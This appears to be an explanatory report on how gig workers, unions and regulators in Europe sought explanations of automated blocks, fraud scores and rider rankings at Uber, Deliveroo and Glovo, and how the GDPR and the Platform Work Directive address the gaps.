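Platforms can use the same example in their own defence. A fraudster who knows the weights and the threshold can see that cancellations and a shared device are not enough to get him blocked. If he keeps his location rating at 0.1, his score cannot rise above 0.55, however often he cancels and however many blocked accounts have used his phone.

Withholding the weights may not prevent this. If three members of a fraud ring each obtain their ratings and total score, they have three equations with three unknowns and can usually calculate the weights. Uber's system checked dozens of rules, so a ring would need many more replies, but it could request them through many accounts.

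The platforms can also point out that many of the people requesting explanations may be fraudsters. If 950 of 1,000 blocked accounts are fraudulent, as in the earlier example of a quick review, and every account holder requests an explanation, 19 out of 20 explanations go to fraudsters.

In September 2024 the district court in The Hague accepted the Dutch bank Bunq's argument that people could use an explanation to evade its fraud detection. According to Metikoš, Bunq said that such evasion could undermine its duties under Dutch financial supervision law. A taxi platform would need another basis for the argument, perhaps protecting passengers from impostor drivers. The ruling came five months before the CJEU's judgment, so it is uncertain how a court would decide the same case now.

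In its draft, the AP accepts that a risk of manipulation can justify a shorter explanation but not a complete refusal. Hogan Lovells reports that the organisation must be specific about what it is protecting, and that a general concern is not enough. It must also tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why. PPC Land adds that the organisation must mention the person's right to complain to the AP and to go to court.

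How much an explanation helps a fraudster depends on which factor it reveals. The surest way to avoid location mismatches is to drive the trips as booked, which is what the platform wants. A driver who learns that cancellations count against him will probably cancel less. But anyone can avoid a device match by buying another phone, so a platform has a better reason to say little about how it recognises devices.

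Honest drivers and fraudsters also need different information. A fraudster planning ahead wants the exact weights and the threshold, which apply to everyone. The driver with the second-hand phone needs to know what the software got wrong about him. The platform could tell him that it linked his phone to a blocked account on 3 March and that it would not have blocked him without this link. He could answer with a receipt showing that he bought the phone on 10 March. A fraudster who received the same message would see that the platform checks for shared devices, but he would already know that from the list of factors. He still would not know how many trips he could fake before the software detected them.

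## What did the companies actually hand over?

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain why it had deactivated three drivers for fraud, including the factors it had considered and their aggregate weights. Six months later the drivers were back in the Amsterdam district court, arguing that Uber still had not properly explained why its software had flagged them.

On 5 October 2023 the court agreed with two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the case, describes Uber's answer in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had sent the two drivers more information about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already found to be little more than symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. Uber argued again that the decision had not been automated,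 but the judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, refused to reopen that question.

Uber owed a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply with the April order. The total had reached €584,000 for 146 days and was still growing. The money was due to the drivers, although newspapers called it a fine, and Uber could stop the total growing by giving them the information. The judge refused to cap the penalties because she thought they could give Uber "sufficient incentive" to comply. She also wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model.

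Uber replied that the court had confirmed that its human teams carried out the reviews, according to TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023). That does not answer the drivers' complaint, because they wanted to know why the software had picked them out for review.

There appears to be no public record of whether Uber appealed, paid the penalties or gave the two drivers more information. Eurofound's record of the case lists no development after October 2023. If Uber did nothing and no court intervened, the penalties would have reached €1 million in January 2024.

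### The explanation that was good enough

The third driver lost because Uber had told him how the software came to flag him. An automated rule had looked at three things:

- the number of cancelled rides for which he received a cancellation fee;
- the number of rides he performed;
- the ratio between the two in a given period.

Uber explained that the rule had flagged possible "cancellation fee fraud" because the driver had collected cancellation fees on a disproportionate number of rides within a short time. The court called this information "clear and, for the time being, sufficient".

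The driver said the explanation was not meaningful because he did not know at what ratio Uber would treat someone as a fraudster. Uber answered that if it revealed the ratio, drivers could easily commit fraud just below it and go unpunished. The judge accepted Uber's argument.

An honest driver could use the explanation to contest the decision. Suppose he completed 30 rides in a week and collected 12 cancellation fees. If he has his trip records, he can look up the cancellations and may find that nine happened outside the same stadium after a concert, where passengers ordered a car and then took a taxi instead. He could send Uber that list.

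But he would first need to know which week to look at, and the passages TechCrunch quotes from the ruling contain no dates or counts. He also could not argue that the rule was too strict. Twelve fees for 30 rides might be normal for drivers who work outside stadiums, but he would need the threshold and other drivers' figures to show this.

The judge was deciding on interim relief, more than a year before the CJEU ruled on trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under that ruling, Uber would have to submit the ratio to an authority or a court but might well be allowed to keep it from the driver.

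Almost three years after the three drivers first sued Uber, the best informed of them had a short description of one rule, and neither this judge nor any other had considered whether the fraud accusations were correct.

### The €10 million fine

Many drivers who never went to court had trouble with ordinary access requests. On 12 June 2020 the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the CNIL on behalf of 21 Uber drivers, and another 151 later joined. The CNIL passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP fined Uber €10 million on 11 December 2023 and set out its reasons in *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) ("Decision to impose an administrative fine on Uber").

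A driver who wanted his data first had to find the request form. In the version of the app that the AP examined, he opened the menu and chose "Help", then "Account and app issues", then "Legal concerns", then "Request your personal Uber data", then "Submit a privacy inquiry", and signed in. Uber argued that an average driver could easily find the form even if it took six clicks, and that long menus work badly on a small screen. The AP accepted that an app needs layers of menus, but objected to combining so many steps with labels that few people would associate with privacy.

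The reply came as CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. A trip might look like this:

`2021-03-04,18:22,7.4,12.60`

A spreadsheet program can turn such lines into columns, but it does not always do so automatically in countries such as France and the Netherlands, where people write decimals with a comma. A driver there may see thousands of lines like the one above. Uber pointed out, correctly, that CSV files are easier to analyse than PDFs, and said that drivers could look up instructions with a search engine. The AP found a violation because Uber had left drivers to work out for themselves how to open the files properly. It did not object to the format itself.

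Drivers needed Uber's guidance notes to understand the columns, but Uber supplied the notes, 26 pages on topics such as telematics and device data, only in English. It argued that French drivers could cope because their licensing exam tests English at level A2, which is enough to read menus and timetables. The AP replied that the notes were far harder than that. It added that candidates need only four correct answers out of 20 in the English part and can offset a poor English score with better scores in other subjects.

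The AP also criticised Uber's privacy statement for being too vague about how long it kept drivers' data. The 2021 version said that Uber kept data as long as necessary for various purposes, and generally for at least seven years after a driver asked it to delete their account. Uber objected that its retention periods differ by country, and sometimes by city, so a full list would add dozens or even hundreds of pages. The AP agreed that Uber could give criteria instead of a list, but only if drivers could use them to work out how long their own data would be kept, which they could not do with "as long as necessary".

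The remaining violations were that Uber gave vague information about transfers of data outside Europe and did not mention the right to data portability by name. The decision therefore penalised Uber for how it informed drivers and delivered their data. The AP did not find that Uber had left data out of its replies or failed to explain an automated decision, so the fine gives little support to claims that the files were incomplete.

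Uber had also fixed several of the problems well before the AP fined it. It introduced a clearly labelled Privacy Center in February 2022 and translated the guidance notes that June. About 120,000 drivers worked for Uber in Europe at the time of the violations, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, so the fine came to roughly €83 per driver. The outcome of Uber's challenge to the fine does not appear to be public.

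### What Worker Info Exchange got from seven companies

Worker Info Exchange tried the same thing on a larger scale. Over eight months in 2021, it processed more than 500 access requests for workers at Amazon Flex, Bolt, Deliveroo, Free Now, Just Eat, Ola and Uber. The figures come from extracts of its report *Managed by Bots*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The requests were also meant to test whether the companies were willing to comply with their legal duties, according to Privacy International's *Managed by Bots*.

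The organisation concluded that companies routinely denied workers access to their data, according to ZDNet's *Ruled by algorithms, gig workers remain powerless against automated decision-making*. The organisation's lead author, Cansu Safak, told Cities Today that companies allege "algorithmic wrongdoing" every day without offering any evidence.

In *Public consultation reference 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2022), Worker Info Exchange's letter to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, James Farrar wrote that companies steered drivers towards a fixed set of data that was far from complete. Uber gave drivers only one month of data from their devices and refused to provide more. That data may be the best evidence for a driver whom Uber has accused of faking his location. If he spends five weeks trying to get an answer from customer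 service before he requests it, the file may no longer include the relevant day.

Many companies accepted requests only through their own apps, so drivers depended on the company for a record of their requests. Farrar wrote that companies could delete this correspondence and often did. A driver might then be unable to prove that the company had missed its one-month deadline.

Most companies also refused to deal with Worker Info Exchange as a representative, although each worker had signed a mandate and proved his identity through an outside service. Uber contacted the drivers directly instead, which Farrar called intimidation. Some of this may have been a precaution, because the files can show where a driver went every day for years, and sending them to the wrong person would be a serious data breach. It is reasonable for a company to check that the driver made the request, but harder to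 justify refusing to deal with his representative once he has confirmed it.

Farrar also accused platforms of labelling ordinary performance management as fraud prevention to keep it secret. He pointed out that many of them used fraud probability scores to decide who got work. A platform could answer that offering fewer rides to suspected fraudsters helps prevent fraud. But the label affects what workers can find out, because a company can plausibly say that fraudsters would exploit its fraud rules if it disclosed them. It would struggle to say the same about a rule that gives fewer rides to drivers who often cancel.

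These claims come from an organisation that was suing Uber and Ola at the time, and the letter does not break down the responses by company. Some of these claims fit with other evidence. Swissinfo's *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'* (2026) reports that Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille until 2019, asked for all his data and said that Uber refused or only partly met each request.

Uber did eventually give Worker Info Exchange the data behind the Oxford study of drivers' pay. Binns and colleagues had to interpret fields from many internal systems, checking them against the drivers' weekly earnings statements, and they built a tool so that staff at Worker Info Exchange could process the files without programming. A driver with only a phone and a few spare hours could not have done this, so even with plenty of data about his trips, he would have had no practical way to find out what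 had happened to him.

### The courier who failed the face check

Pa Edrissa Manjang delivered food for Uber Eats in the UK. The app required him to take photos of his face so that software could check he was the account holder. In 2021 Uber removed him after failed checks and told him it had found repeated mismatches.

Manjang is Black and knew that facial recognition often works less well for people who are not white. He appealed and insisted that a human look at his photos, but said he did not succeed, according to Gizmodo. In earlier jobs he had been able to talk to his employer. "You feel like you're working for a computer," he said.

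Manjang learned from the word "mismatch" that he had failed the check, but not why. Such software usually calculates how similar two photos are and rejects the new one if the score is too low. The score may be low because someone else is using the account, because the light is bad or because the software is less accurate for faces like his. To tell which was the cause, he would have needed the photos with their scores, the score required to pass, and a record of what any human reviewer had seen in the photos.

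Even that would not have shown whether the software discriminated. Suppose it wrongly rejects white couriers in one of every 500 checks and Black couriers in one of every 100. Over 200 checks, a white courier can expect 0.4 false rejections and a Black courier two. Neither could detect this difference from his own file. The error rates describe groups and are not anyone's personal data, so a copy of Manjang's data would not have included them.

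He brought a race discrimination claim, which Uber settled in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on whether the check was discriminatory. The scores, threshold and error rates do not appear to have become public.

### Would not tell, could not tell, or never wrote it down?

A company may explain little because it does not want to reveal its reasons, because it kept the data but cannot reconstruct how the software used them, or because it never recorded the reasons. A driver who receives three vague sentences cannot tell which of these happened.

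The evidence for refusal is the strongest. Uber explained the cancellation rule to the third driver, so it still knew years later how the software had worked for at least one flag. It withheld the threshold on purpose and told the court why. For the other two drivers, it cited trade secrets and claimed that humans had made the decision. Neither argument suggests that Uber had lost the information, and a company facing €4,000 a day in penalties would probably have told the judge if it had.

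Uber must also have had a record of the passenger fares that disappeared from the files it handed over, because it charged the passengers. It may have had a defensible reason to leave the fares out, such as the passengers' privacy.

There is less evidence that companies could not reconstruct their decisions. For a simple rule like the one about cancellations, Uber would need the version of the rule in force that day, the threshold and the driver's counts. Reconstructing the pay for a single trip could be much harder, because Uber would need the exact model it used at that moment and all the model's inputs, perhaps including how many other drivers were nearby. If Uber has since retrained the model and did not keep the old version, nobody can rerun the calculation.

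No source shows that this has happened at Uber. Its disordered files show only that it did not give drivers a connected record of each decision, and its engineers may have one. In its 2026 claim, WIE International alleges that drivers still do not know which data Uber uses about them, what it concludes from those data or how this affects their pay and rides. Uber may be unwilling or unable to tell them, and the court may have to find out which.

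The best evidence of missing records comes from the 2023 appeal, in which Uber gave no examples of its risk team speaking to blocked drivers before deciding. Either the team hardly ever spoke to drivers or nobody recorded the conversations.

Some records may also be missing because the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Uber's one-month limit on device data could reflect a policy of early deletion, though Worker Info Exchange describes it as a refusal. A clear retention period would let a driver check which explanation is right and tell him how quickly he has to act. Uber's privacy statement did not contain one, so the part of the AP's decision on retention periods is useful to drivers.

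Each cause needs a different remedy. A daily penalty can get a company to release a rule it has on file, but it doesn't help a driver whose reviewer closed his account in 2019 without recording why. A court can still count the missing record against the company, as the Court of Appeal did in 2023.

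## What could unions and regulators obtain that individual workers could not?

An access request shows a worker his own data, but many faults in a scoring system become visible only when someone compares workers or examines the rules that apply to all of them. Unions and regulators can do this. In December 2019, three unions of Italy's CGIL confederation sued Deliveroo under discrimination law, which applies whether or not a human took part in the decision.

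### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

The unions objected to the system riders used to book work sessions for the following week. The Tribunale di Bologna, the city's court of first instance, described it in an order of 31 December 2020. The calendar opened every Monday at 11 a.m. for the 15 per cent of riders with the best statistics, at 3 p.m. for the next 25 per cent and at 5 p.m. for everyone else. The last group, 60 per cent of riders, could book only the sessions the others had left.

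Antonio Prisco, a rider from Naples who had been in all three groups, told the court that he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

A rider's group depended on two indices, reliability and participation. His reliability fell if he booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. To log in, he had to be inside the delivery zone he had booked, and the app checked this using his phone's location. His participation depended on how often he was available at the busiest times, 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

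A rider who was on strike or sick therefore lost points, just like one who had skipped work for leisure. Deliveroo replied that a sick or striking rider could log in without delivering anything. The court pointed out that a striking rider would then have to turn up at his place of work, and that a sick rider usually can't leave the house. Strikers could not cancel in advance either, because Deliveroo would then have had time to replace them.

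Deliveroo said that the platform did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider had missed a session. The unions called this "blindness", and the court found that it was the source of the potential for discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law prohibits it on grounds that include disability and personal beliefs, and the courts treat union activity as a personal belief.

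A platform has some reason not to ask why riders miss shifts, because health and union membership are among the most sensitive kinds of data under the GDPR, and a company that excuses strikers has to find out who they are. But Deliveroo could have let riders give a reason if they wished, or stopped penalising absences. It already made some exceptions. Its own witness explained that if an accident had kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or the site had crashed, staff corrected his statistics with a program that simulated his attendance. The court concluded that Deliveroo could consider the reasons for an absence when it wanted to, and had chosen not to do so for illness or strikes.

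### How the court managed without the formula

Deliveroo never told the court exactly how it calculated riders' statistics, but the judge could still rule because indirect discrimination depends on a rule's effects. She needed to know that missing a session lowered a rider's score and that a lower score meant a later booking time. Deliveroo disputed neither point.

The parties did disagree about whether cancelling less than 24 hours before a session affected a rider's statistics. Deliveroo said it did not, but its website warned riders that it might. Prisco testified that a late cancellation had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo's witness first denied any effect on reliability, then accepted that a late cancellation could affect participation. The court ruled against Deliveroo on this point.

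Italian discrimination law also eased the unions' burden of proof. They had to present facts from which the court could presume discrimination, and Deliveroo then had to prove there was none. The judge added that Deliveroo was best placed to produce evidence about its own algorithm, so its failure to explain the calculation counted against it. Three months later, the Amsterdam district court gave the deactivated Uber drivers no comparable help in proving their case.

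The unions also did not have to name a rider who had lost work, because Italian law allows representative organisations to sue over collective discrimination when nobody can directly identify the victims. Riders still supplied much of the evidence. *Controvento* (2026), a handbook by NIdiL CGIL, one of the three unions, recounts that Prisco spent months noting waiting times, scores and penalties, and collecting screenshots and chats from other riders.

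Deliveroo had stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the order, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The court disagreed because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages. It ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling and pay the unions €50,000. The order gave no compensation to riders who had spent months in the third group. The Bologna Court of Appeal upheld the finding of discrimination on 14 December 2023.

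*Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), an article in an Italian labour law journal, calls the case probably the first European ruling on algorithmic discrimination. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, describes bans on discrimination as a powerful tool for making employers open up their algorithms. These bans apply only if the disadvantage is connected to a protected characteristic, so a rider who lost his place in the first group because of a faulty GPS signal would have had no discrimination claim.

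The unions used the same approach against Glovo, whose Italian company is Foodinho. According to NIdiL CGIL, the Tribunale di Palermo ruled on 17 November 2023 that three criteria in the "excellence score" Glovo gave each rider were discriminatory. The "contribution" and "high-demand hours" criteria disadvantaged older riders, disabled riders and those with caring duties. The "high-demand hours" criterion also disadvantaged observant Jews, who do not work on the Sabbath. The third criterion penalised "no-shows", which included strikers.

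The court rejected one of the unions' claims, that Glovo's facial recognition discriminated by geographic origin. It awarded the unions €40,000 and ordered Glovo to consult them and then draw up a plan for removing the effects of the other discrimination it had found.

### What Glovo had to tell the unions

In 2022 Italy gave unions a right to information that does not depend on discrimination. The Transparency Decree requires companies to tell workers and representative unions about automated systems they use to manage or monitor work. If a company refuses, a union can use a fast procedure under the 1970 Workers' Statute against anti-union conduct.

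The Palermo court first applied the decree to a platform on 31 March 2023, when it ordered Uber Eats to give one of the unions the required information. The order against Glovo on 20 June 2023 was more detailed. NIdiL CGIL lists what the company had to disclose within 15 days:

- which aspects of the riders' work the automated systems affected, and for what purposes;
- how the systems assigned orders, calculated the excellence score, disconnected riders and monitored them;
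- the categories of data and the main parameters, with their weight and how they interacted;
- how the company checked the systems and corrected their decisions;
- how accurate, robust and secure the systems were;
- whether they might have discriminatory effects.

The last two items go beyond what an individual worker can get with an access request. Manjang, the courier who failed Uber Eats' face checks, could not have found the software's error rates in his own file. A union could use this order to ask Glovo how accurate its systems were for everyone. But the list contains nothing about any particular rider, so a union that received all of it would know how much a missed session counted, but not whether Glovo had wrongly recorded one for a rider in Palermo on 3 March.

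The unions and a legal commentator disagree about how far the order limits trade secret protection. NIdiL CGIL writes that a company cannot invoke trade secrets when workers' fundamental rights are at stake. But Sgroi (2023), in *Rivendicazioni sindacali e nuovi diritti*, summarises the ruling as a duty to inform with an exception for certain protected information. The union therefore probably overstates the ruling.

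The Turin case shows how quickly the procedure can work. The unions wrote to Glovo on 20 April 2023 and sued two weeks later. Glovo sent them some information in May, then a longer document at 8.11 p.m. on 5 July, the evening before the hearing. At the hearing, it asked the judge to close the case because it had now complied.

Glovo had argued that the unions were not representative enough to be entitled to the information. But it had sent them the document without reservation, and the Tribunale di Torino took this as a sign that Glovo accepted they were. In August the court ruled against the company. The document was too vague about the parameters, the logic of the decisions and the risk of discrimination, according to NIdiL CGIL. The court ordered Glovo to provide the missing information and to publish the ruling for 15 days in the couriers' section of its website.

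The unions obtained a court order within four months, but getting the information was harder. Glovo challenged the Palermo order of June 2023, and the court rejected the challenge only on 15 December 2025. By then, almost three years after the unions' first letter, Glovo still had not told them how much each parameter counted towards the score or whether some outweighed others. The court accepted that Glovo did not have to hand over the mathematical formula, but held that general descriptions were not enough because the score affected riders' access to work.

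### What inspectors found

A data protection authority can enter a company's offices, question its staff and examine its software. The Italian authority, the Garante Privacy, inspected Deliveroo's Italian company on 19 and 20 June 2019. The inspectors found that Deliveroo recorded riders' positions every 12 seconds and kept their routes for six months, far more than it needed to assign an order. The inspection led to a fine of €2.5 million on 22 July 2021.

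On 10 June 2021, the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. The company's excellence score for riders came from a formula that penalised those who refused orders or were too slow to accept them. Foodinho also lacked adequate safeguards for human intervention. *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), from the labour law newsletter Wikilabour, reports that the company had to change how it processed riders' data and check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate.

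Foodinho challenged the fine in a Milan court, which annulled the order because it considered the amount excessive. According to the Tribunale di Torino, the Milan court still confirmed the Garante's findings. These findings helped riders in other cases. In July 2023, the Turin Court of Appeal cited the description of the score when it held that Glovo's riders were employees, reasoning that a rider who loses points for refusing a delivery is not really free to refuse it.

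The Garante's second inspection of Foodinho began after a news report, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024), and covered more than 35,000 riders. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) imposed a fine of €5 million. Until August 2023, the app tracked riders even when they had closed it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

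The app also sent information about riders' movements to third parties that Foodinho had not disclosed. Investigators found this by analysing the app's network traffic, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, suspects that Foodinho had not analysed this traffic itself until the investigators asked. If so, Foodinho could have answered a rider's access request honestly and still left out these recipients.

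Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists Article 22(3), on the safeguards for automated decisions, among the provisions Foodinho breached. The Garante ordered Foodinho to let riders have a person review such decisions, and to suspend facial recognition unless it had a proper legal basis. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) adds that the company had to prevent customer feedback from leading to improper or discriminatory ratings.

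The Palermo court had rejected the unions' discrimination claim about facial recognition a year earlier, but riders could still benefit from the Garante's order. The two outcomes are compatible because the court considered whether the software put riders of a certain origin at a disadvantage, while the Garante considered whether Foodinho was allowed to process scans of anyone's face.

### The €825 million fine

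The Dutch authority, the AP, imposed the largest penalty in any of these disputes. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023.

The case arose from complaints by 171 French drivers, which had also led to the €10 million fine over access to data. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP found that Uber had broken Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions and had told drivers less about those decisions than Article 13 requires.

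The finding on Article 22 concerns three kinds of block. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as making detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also temporarily blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. The AP found that no human had taken part in any of these decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" if they have such consequences.

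Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The AP maintains that software sometimes made permanent decisions about drivers with low ratings. Records of who closed those accounts, and when, should settle the matter, and Uber presumably has them. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told the Dutch site DutchNews it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts by software alone. This suggests that it once did, contrary to what it told Reuters, though the wording may be the journalists'.

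Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If those drivers were the only ones affected, the fine would be about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers only one year of the period and excludes temporary blocks, which probably affected many more people. The AP has not published a total.

The size of the fine reflects Uber's revenue more than drivers' losses. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The ceiling was therefore about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that, as PPC Land (2026) calculates. A fine has to be large to deter a company of this size, so the amount does not measure how much harm the blocks did.

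Uber has appealed, and the case was still pending in early October, according to the European Data Protection Board. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations. Neither side had published the full decision when the fine became known, so it is unclear how the AP dealt with the exceptions in Article 22(2). Uber could argue, for instance, that it has to block a suspected impostor at once to perform its contracts. Even if that were right, Uber would still owe drivers the Article 22(3) safeguards.

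### Why did temporary blocks count in 2026 but not in 2021?

In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court held that Uber's temporary fraud blocks did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. But according to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, its Dutch counterpart, the AP, considered the effect significant because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money through Uber.

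Part of the explanation is that the Court of Appeal had reversed the district court in 2023 and held that temporary blocks could meet the threshold, so the AP's view was no longer unusual in the Netherlands. The district court and the AP also had different tasks. The court was deciding a dispute between Uber and four drivers on the facts they put forward, and the drivers were mainly concerned that they had permanently lost their accounts. The AP investigated a practice that had gone on for years and could demand information from Uber.

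Uber's point that most blocks were brief still matters. Suppose a driver earns €150 a day through the app. He may lose nothing if Uber blocks him for 20 minutes while he takes a new photo, but a four-day block would cost him €600 and he might miss a car payment. A court could therefore reasonably want to know how long the blocks lasted before it upholds the fine.

However, when a block begins, nobody knows how long it will last, because that depends on how soon an employee opens the file. If the effect counted only once a block had lasted several days, the driver would have no right to human intervention during the days when he needed it most. This is a good reason to judge a block by the harm it can be expected to do if nobody intervenes, even if most blocks are short.

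### Which route got workers the most?

The table compares five of the cases. The times run from the first lawsuit, request, inspection or complaint to the result in the same row.

| Case | What it revealed | Time | What the workers or unions got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated Uber drivers, Amsterdam | One fraud rule, without its threshold | Almost 3 years | An explanation for one driver; daily penalties owed to two others |
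| Unions against Deliveroo, Bologna | The booking groups and the exceptions for accidents and crashes | 1 year | A declaration of discrimination; €50,000 for the unions |
| Unions against Glovo, Palermo | General information, but not the weights | 6 months to the order; weights still missing after almost 3 years | A right to detailed information |
| Garante's inspection of Deliveroo | How often it recorded riders' positions and how long it kept them | 2 years | A €2.5 million fine, none of it for riders |
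| AP's investigation of Uber | Which blocks had no human involvement | 6 years | A finding against Uber, under appeal; no compensation |

The Italian unions obtained their rulings fastest. In Bologna they built their case from Deliveroo's website and riders' experience, so they did not need to see inside the algorithm. In Palermo they asked for the algorithm's inner workings and got an order even sooner, but then met much the same resistance as the drivers in Amsterdam. To bring such a case, a union needs lawyers, money and enough members in the trade for a court to accept it as representative. In Palermo in 2023, Uber Eats avoided several of the unions' demands because the unions could not show that they met the formal requirements for workplace representatives.

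Inspectors have the best access but can be very slow. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on the French drivers' behalf in June 2020, and the AP began its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The decision on automated blocks came more than five years after the investigation began. By then, a driver who had wrongly lost his account in 2019 would long since have had to find other work. The AP was handling several violations from the same complaint, which probably added to the delay. They included the transfers of drivers' data to the United States, for which it fined Uber €290 million in 2024. Uber is also still contesting the two earlier fines, according to PPC Land.

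A regulator can, however, act for people who would never have complained. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to have a person step in after an automated decision. People who don't know about this right will not invoke Article 22 when a platform blocks them, but they benefit if the regulator makes the platform provide a human reviewer for everyone.

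None of these routes replaced the others. The Swiss group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers request their data, and those requests eventually led to the Dutch investigation. Its founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action to seek compensation from Uber. If the AP's finding survives the appeal, the drivers will have strong evidence that the blocks were unlawful. They will still need their own records from Uber to show how long each block lasted and what they would otherwise have earned.

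## Do the new laws repair the weaknesses that the cases exposed?

The lawsuits and investigations exposed five gaps in the protection that the GDPR gives workers:

- If a human took a meaningful part in a decision, the company does not have to explain its software, at least on the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's reading.
- Judges and regulators disagreed about which decisions affect a worker significantly enough for Article 22, especially when it came to temporary blocks and fares.
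- A company can close an account without giving specific reasons, and the worker then has to ask for them.
- Unions have hardly any rights of their own under the GDPR. The Italian unions won by using national law.
- Remedies are slow, and a wrongly blocked driver may wait years for a ruling.

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive on platform work and a law on AI, both of which address some of these gaps. The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that could widen some of the gaps.

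### What the Platform Work Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, comes closest to repairing these weaknesses. According to its recital 8, people who work through platforms often can't get an explanation for an automated decision, discuss it with a human contact or contest it.

The most important change is the definition in Article 2, which covers systems that platforms use "to take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. A platform therefore owes an explanation even if a human made the final decision. Under the directive, the driver who lost in Amsterdam because Uber had interviewed him could have asked what the software contributed, since its flag had at least supported the decision.

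The definition still requires a significant effect, but it lists the kinds of decision the legislators had in mind, including those about access to assignments, earnings, and restricting, suspending or terminating an account. A platform might still argue that 50 pence on one fare is too little to matter, but that argument is much weaker because the definition counts "the pricing of individual assignments" as part of earnings.

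Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers which main parameters a system uses, how important each is relative to the others, and how a worker's own data or behaviour influences the result. They must do this by the worker's first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever the worker asks. A company that introduced something like Uber's dynamic pay in the EU would have to explain the main factors in advance. It could probably keep the exact weights secret, because a ranking of the factors arguably shows their "relative importance".

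Article 7 bans some uses of data altogether. A platform may not collect data about a worker while he is neither working nor offering to work, as Foodinho's app did, or use data to predict whether he will take collective action. It also may not identify him by comparing his face with a database, though it might still be allowed to check a selfie against his own account photo.

Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions. Automatic blocks like Uber's would therefore be unlawful, however short.

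Platforms can reasonably object that if an impostor logs in to a driver's account at 3 a.m., the software may detect it within seconds, but passengers are at risk until an employee reviews the case. A company of Uber's size can keep reviewers on duty all night, but a small delivery platform may struggle to. It might argue that asking for a new photo before the next trip is a login check rather than a restriction of the account, and a court would have to decide whether that is right.

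The directive also does not specify how much the human has to do. Article 10(2) requires the staff who oversee a system to have the competence, training and authority to override it, and protects them from dismissal for doing that job. But it does not clearly require these same people to decide on individual accounts. Courts will probably still need something like the 2023 Amsterdam test to deal with employees who approve every flag. The test matters less than before, because workers keep their right to an explanation and a review whatever its result.

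Software may still set pay and assign rides, since Article 10(5) otherwise covers only decisions of "equivalent detriment". If a platform quietly stopped offering rides to a driver it suspected, as Ola did, he could argue that it had in effect suspended him, but he would first have to notice. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) raises this problem for freelancers on marketplaces such as Upwork, where client invitations can gradually stop. Freelancers who never see their search ranking can hardly ask for an explanation of it.

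### Reasons on the day, and a reply within two weeks

A driver who loses his account should no longer receive only a vague message about fraud. Article 11 requires the platform to give him a written statement of reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The same duty applies if the platform suspends him or refuses to pay for work he has done. For other decisions made or supported by software, he can ask for an oral or written explanation. The platform must also name a contact person he can discuss the facts with.

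The worker can then request a review. The platform has two weeks to send a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" written reply, much less time than the GDPR allows for a complex access request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

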